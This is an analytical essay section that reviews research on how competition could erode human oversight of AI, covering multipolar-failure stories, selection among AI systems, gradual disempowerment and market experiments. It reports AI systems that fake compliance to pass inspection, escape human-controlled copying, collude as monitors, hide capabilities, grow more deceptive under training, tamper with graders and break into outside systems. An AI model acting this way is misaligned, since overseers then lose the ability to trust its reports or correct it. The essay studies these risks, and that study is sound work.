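In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a similar story in more detail. Companies adopt software that advises managers, and the managers soon let it run their staff. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones trade with each other, replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Because people get cheap goods, courts find no harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone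 agrees that something is wrong, people depend too much on the web to shut it down. It eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need.

Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. In the banking version, countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Both versions end the same way as the original. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues regardless of which agents perform which steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course by eliminating whoever is slow. Aligning one AI system or shutting down one company therefore leaves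 a gap that a rival fills.

That argument is convincing, but it does not show that competition alone would produce the disaster. The companies in the story also pursue goals that came out of training and that nobody fully understands. If all of them did what their owners wanted, the owners would at least share a strong interest in agreeing on a common rule before the oxygen ran out. Critch wants to work on both problems, by giving all the agents strong preferences against pushing people aside and by reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, which he says researchers still have to determine. He adds that some agent-agnostic processes are good, and that industries have sometimes competed to improve safety.

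One of his shorter stories is about human review. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks. In one version, the system retaliates automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people have to give the order, but they have public instructions to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. They obey, and the result is the same. People who must act on whatever a machine reports are not really reviewing its decisions. Competition could leave them in place long after their judgment has stopped affecting what happens.

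Critch credits Alexander with the term "ascended economy". He lists "Meditations on Moloch" separately as a less direct predecessor, and says that the production web reminded several colleagues of the essay. He also writes, mistakenly, that the essay does not directly mention AI. Alexander discusses both a paperclip-making superintelligence and the Gardener in it.

### Selection among the AI systems themselves

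Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI systems instead of the companies that use them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems meet the conditions for selection because they differ in goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones or in imitation of them, and the more useful ones spread. AI systems could eventually go through several generations in minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

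Hendrycks expects companies to check an AI's work carefully at first, then drop the checks as wasteful after months or years without a correction. They then give the system broader tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, and eventually a bank account and the power to hire and fire. He also argues that systems with weak constraints outperform systems with strong ones, because an agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and sometimes more. Selection can also favor systems that are hard to shut down, since users will keep a system that is deeply entangled in daily operations longer than one they can easily switch off. In war, leaders who expect certain defeat unless they match the enemy's autonomous weapons may accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own.

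More options can be a disadvantage, however. A customer who cannot watch an agent may pay extra for one that is unable to cheat, and a company whose agent breaks the law may have to pay for the damage. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on such penalties staying small. He also uses "selfish" broadly, for any behavior that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions, so software that takes over someone's job counts. Selection may well favor selfishness in that sense without favoring systems that resist correction.

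His remedies include better training goals, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, inspection of systems' inner workings, regulation, and a coalition of AI systems that restrains any member trying to seize power. Above all, he wants companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. He cites *Superintelligence* for its paperclip maximizer and argues that such an obsessive machine would do badly among rivals. His reference list includes neither Bostrom's 2004 paper nor anything by Alexander. His prediction that AIs able to edit their own code will discard every value except spreading closely resembles Alexander's upload that deletes its love of art, but nothing in the paper indicates that he took the idea from Alexander.

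### Breeding AI like dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for selection, but they argue that selection tends to produce selfish creatures when nobody is choosing among them with a purpose in mind. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit their temperaments, and differ in how many puppies they have. But breeders often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding, so many breeds have become docile. Developers similarly choose which AI systems to build, release and retire, and most developers want obedient systems.

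Competition between breeders need not change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators set standards. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, though early critics expected competition to erode its standards. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular summary of the paper, Boudry (2025) extends the argument to rival states, which want powerful AI but not AI that turns on its makers.

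This is Alexander's third brake, that competitors often win by giving people what they want. Here customers and regulators act as the breeders. It has the same limits. Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a customer may never learn that a company has stopped reviewing its AI's decisions, just as Alexander's coffee drinkers did not know about the pesticide. Armstrong also asked whether enough of one quality can make up for a lack of another, or whether competitors need a minimum of each. Few passengers would accept an unsafe flight for a cheaper ticket, so airlines have to stay safe even when they compete on price. It is unclear whether buyers of AI will insist on review in the same way.

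Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argues that people under pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so their deliberate choices have the same effect as natural selection. The two-company example partly supports him, since both companies deliberately drop review. But they drop it to gain 2, and their AI may be completely docile. A system could work for weeks without asking for approval and still stop as soon as someone told it to. Boudry and Friederich therefore have a good case against the claim that markets will produce AIs that fight to survive, but a much weaker one against the claim that markets will reward AIs that nobody supervises.

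Boudry and Friederich also say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed AI for killing, as people have bred dogs for fighting. Developers understand modern AI systems poorly, though breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genes. A system that knew what its developers were looking for might pretend to be docile. They reply that the system would already need selfish motives to do this, so deception cannot explain where those motives come from.

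Their main concession concerns AI systems that copy themselves without supervision, which they compare to animals that go feral. The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that if such systems competed for computing time and money over many generations, the systems could come to seek dominance and resist shutdown, which would put people in grave danger. But the philosophers think that even then, very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Much therefore depends on how long people control which systems get copied.

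### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose that control without any AI escaping. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and shop, and partly because these institutions cannot run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labor. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law voluntarily. Even harmful ideologies have had to leave enough followers alive to spread them.

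AI could remove this dependence. Companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that hand more control to AI. Companies and workers stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up that replacement. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early prosperity would not reliably predict what follows.

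Here people lose the influence that came from being needed, and Alexander's third brake fails in every institution at once. This is also the best answer to the domestication objection, because customers and voters cannot act as breeders once they have little money or power. In a milder version, people grow richer while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks, as in Bostrom's account of dilution. In a harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2016 piece by Alexander, almost certainly "Ascended Economy?", for the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves.

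Voters could still act while they have power, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one area weakens people's defenses in others. They want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, and policies that protect it. They think aligning individual AI systems is not enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption. A serious accident or a political backlash could interrupt it and give people time to act while institutions still need them.

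MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss a similar worry, which they call "value erosion". They cite Kulveit and colleagues and unpublished 2019 notes by Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher. Their reference list includes nothing by Alexander, Critch or Hendrycks, and only a 2017 piece on philanthropy by Bostrom, so any influence from the two older texts is indirect. They also separate two effects. Reckless countries and companies may grow faster and so make up more of the world, even if nobody changes their standards. Careful ones may also lower their standards to keep up. A local penalty can keep careful companies from lowering their standards, but it cannot stop reckless ones elsewhere from outgrowing them.

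MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will make cooperation easier. AI negotiators could share their clients' secrets with each other, then report only the agreement and delete the rest. Other AI systems could enforce treaties that nobody can enforce now. This would give competitors the common rule that the competition argument assumes they lack. But companies that all profit from dropping review would not want such a deal, so the people at risk would have to get a rule some other way.

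## What models, experiments and company conduct show

In the two-company example, any penalty above 2 keeps human review in place, and raising it further does no harm. But raising a penalty further can backfire in a model by the MIT researchers Lo and Zhao. Their paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), treats AI systems as a population in which some types copy themselves faster than others, depending partly on how people respond to them.

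### A penalty can be too large

While people still control which systems get copied, four types compete:

- The self-directed type puts all its resources into making more copies of itself.
- The compliant type spends some of its resources on a service to people.
- The display type is self-directed but pays to look compliant.
- The escape type pays to copy itself where people have no control.

Inspectors judge each system, and a system they judge self-directed loses a share of its copies, called the penalty. In the paper's numerical case, compliance reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, display by 15 percent and escape by 20 percent. The inspectors miss 10 percent of self-directed systems and wrongly punish 10 percent of compliant ones. They never catch the display type and cannot reach the escape type. The table shows how many copies each type leaves, relative to an unpunished self-directed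 system.

| Type | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.3 | Penalty 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

For a penalty P, a self-directed system leaves 1 − 0.9P copies, a compliant one leaves 0.9 × (1 − 0.1P), and the display type, which only looks compliant, leaves 0.85. The self-directed type wins when P is below about 0.123, because the penalty is too small to be worth avoiding. The compliant type wins from there until P reaches about 0.556, and the display type wins above that. At penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the winners are therefore the self-directed, compliant and display types, respectively.

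The penalty has an upper limit because inspectors sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake, which doesn't hurt fakes. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, any penalty above about 0.11 would work at a 5 percent error rate. Doubling the error rate to 20 percent would shrink the range to between about 0.16 and 0.28, and at 30 percent no penalty would work. With these numbers, a regulator would gain more from better inspection than from larger fines. The limit also depends on the assumption that fakes always pass. If inspectors caught fakes as often as they wrongly punished compliant systems, the limit would disappear, because display would carry the same risk as compliance and cost more.

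Models that only appear to behave well do sometimes escape detection. Lo and Zhao cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that strong training against misbehavior in a model's written reasoning led the model to hide the misbehavior instead of giving it up.

Penalties also stop working when people lose control over copying. If compliance reduces a system's growth by 5 percent per training cycle and nothing else rewards it, then after 50 cycles the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value. Repair could still reward compliance, because a fault in shared software or hardware can disable a whole family of AI systems at once, and people may choose to restore the helpful ones first. Suppose such faults strike in 2 percent of cycles and helping people all the time reduces growth by 10 percent. If people always restore the right systems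 and AI cannot restore itself, the fastest-growing family helps people 20 percent of the time. Once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, the fastest-growing family does not help at all. This makes the worry of Kulveit and colleagues more precise, since AI could stop serving people long before it stopped needing them altogether.

Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their model assumes that compliance is costly, so it cannot support the competition argument's premise that deference reduces performance. Compliance in the model also differs from deference, since a system might comply by providing public-health services, one of their examples, and still resist shutdown.

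### When the monitors are AI systems too

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers monitors who belong to the population they watch. Aligned AIs leave people a share of the available resources, while misaligned AIs keep everything and so grow faster unless monitors catch them and take some of it away. Misaligned AIs spread whenever their expected loss from being caught is smaller than the share aligned AIs give up.

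If the monitors are themselves AIs, and misaligned monitors report nobody, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. Suppose aligned AIs leave 20 percent of their resources to people, fully aligned monitors would catch 80 percent of misaligned AIs, and an AI loses half its resources when caught. If 40 percent of AIs are misaligned, monitors catch 48 percent of them. The expected loss is 24 percent, more than aligned AIs give up, so misalignment declines. If 60 percent are misaligned, monitors catch only 32 percent of them, the expected loss falls to 16 percent, and misaligned AIs take over. The tipping point is 50 percent misaligned. If aligned AIs gave up only 10 percent, the tipping point would be 75 percent.

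Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population. Sanctions in the model include developers retiring a system and customers leaving it, so the human selection that Boudry and Friederich compare to dog breeding would count, as long as people can tell which systems are harmful. That may get harder, because if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI might hide its abilities to keep running.

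In this model, one well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect people. Every AI that cares about people at all benefits when another AI provides for them, so each prefers to leave the giving to others. The most caring AI gives first, and its share of total resources shrinks as the others keep theirs and grow. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people eventually end up no better off than before AI, or worse off. This is the dilution Bostrom describes, with generosity as the competitive disadvantage. But the result doesn't cover an AI that stops its rivals, as Alexander's Gardener would. An aligned AI could also save first and give later, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, although people would still need food in the meantime.

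Another of Mohseni's results concerns an AI that has nearly all the bargaining power and deals with people who value being able to correct it. The AI accepts correction only if it cares enough about them, and the amount of care required rises with the chance that they will actually correct it. Suppose people value control and consumption equally, and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. To accept correction, the AI must then give human welfare a weight of about 17 percent if the chance of being corrected is 10 percent, and a weight of 50 percent if the chance is 50 percent.

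These conclusions depend on assumptions that Mohseni states but does not test. The main ones are that AIs which keep more resources spread faster, and that AI needs people less as it becomes more capable.

### Honesty in simulated markets

In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) tested how competing for approval affects AI models' honesty. They trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to win over three simulated audiences: customers comparing sales pitches, voters comparing campaign statements, and social media users comparing posts about the news. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played 20 audience members with different biographies.

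They used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the audience's comments on both messages. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the resulting messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent would be a tie with the original model.

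| Audience and model | Win rate against original | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Customers, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Voters, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Voters, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media users, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media users, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of these six cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama produced about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand, which the paper reports as a 14 percent rise. The abstract lists that rise alongside a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The largest relative increase was 188.6 percent, for Qwen on social media, where the rate rose from 1.7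 to 4.8 percent.

Winning more and misleading more did not always go together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but barely more successful, while Llama's social media posts won more often and became more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined only by facts such as age and income. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

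The best evidence about buyers comes from a test with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, they judged only the descriptions and did not use the products. In one example from the study, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product information did not mention the material. A customer who bought that case might return it and warn others. The experiment leaves out such returns and warnings, on which Alexander's third brake depends.

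In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, bid for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders had private information about their own skills, costs and schedules, and a client chose between them using only their public statements. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor with access to the private information. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

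When the prompts did not mention deception, the models won between 2 and 10 percent of bids before the rewrite and between 20 and 48 percent after it. The auditor found at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before the rewrite and in 90 to 98 percent afterward, so competition did not introduce the lying. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, while the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64 to 78 percent. Some of the increase in wins may have come from better salesmanship.

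Agents guided toward honesty could also win, and Gemini won every bid under this guidance. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct deceptive claims per session when guided toward honesty, compared with fewer than four without the guidance. Deceptive strategies also transferred better to new situations. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won every time with a strategy guided toward deception and 67 percent of the time with one guided toward honesty. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is evolutionarily stable, which would mean that a few honest agents could not spread among deceivers, but a single rewrite cannot establish this.

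Neither experiment tested whether an AI accepts correction or shutdown. The results are relevant to deference in two limited ways. People who review an AI's work often rely on its own account of what it did, so dishonesty weakens review. And if training to win can make an AI less likely to follow an instruction to be truthful, it might also make it less likely to follow an instruction to ask for permission, though that would need to be tested.

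The simulated clients and voters also could not remember who had lied to them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) explain in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this matters because selection favors cooperation when partners meet repeatedly and can recognize each other, when cheating damages a reputation or brings punishment, and when all this happens before the harm builds up. Markets also need low transaction costs, well-defined rights and limited harm to outsiders.

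Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI deployment violates these conditions, because many interactions are anonymous or go through intermediaries, and owners can retrain a system or hide who is responsible for it. This applies more to unknown agents trading online than to OpenAI, which customers can identify and deal with repeatedly. Cooperation among AI systems can also harm people. The paper cites pricing agents that settled on prices above the competitive level, which benefits sellers at buyers' expense.

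### What AI companies have done

AI companies already delegate work to AI agents on a large scale. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

The competition argument predicts this kind of delegation, but people can delegate work without giving up the power to correct or stop the agents. An AI that works alone may still stop when told to, and asking for approval at every step doesn't guarantee that an AI will accept shutdown. But delegation can weaken correction without anyone intending it. If an engineer who used to check all the work now gets ten times as much from AI systems and checks the same amount as before, the share checked falls from 100 percent to 10. The engineer still has the authority to reject any of it but never sees most of it. A better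 measure of deference would record how often supervisors change or stop the work, and whether the system complies.

A more direct test came in September 2026, when OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says the company confirmed the decision. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It also acted without asking users for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools that might be unsafe.

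OpenAI had a more autonomous and less deferential model ready to sell and chose not to sell it. That supports Boudry and Friederich's view of developers as breeders, but it is only one decision, and Zeff describes such decisions as rare. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers suffer directly when an agent misreports its actions or exceeds its instructions. The case is weaker evidence about harms to outsiders, which customers have less reason to punish. It also shows only that OpenAI rejects models that visibly fail its tests, and a model of Lo and Zhao's display type would have passed them.

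Companies can also lose control without choosing to give it up. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that agents can overstep the limits their developers set, but not that markets reward companies for letting them.

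Armed forces may choose differently from OpenAI. A company can withhold one model and still sell the next, but the leaders in Hendrycks's example expect to lose a war without autonomous weapons, and they may not be able to recover from that loss.

Existing rules restrict some of what competition encourages. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the election task, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. US law prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a seller whose AI lies to customers risks a penalty. But because the penalty is for lying, it gives the seller a reason to keep human review only if review prevents enough lies to pay for itself.
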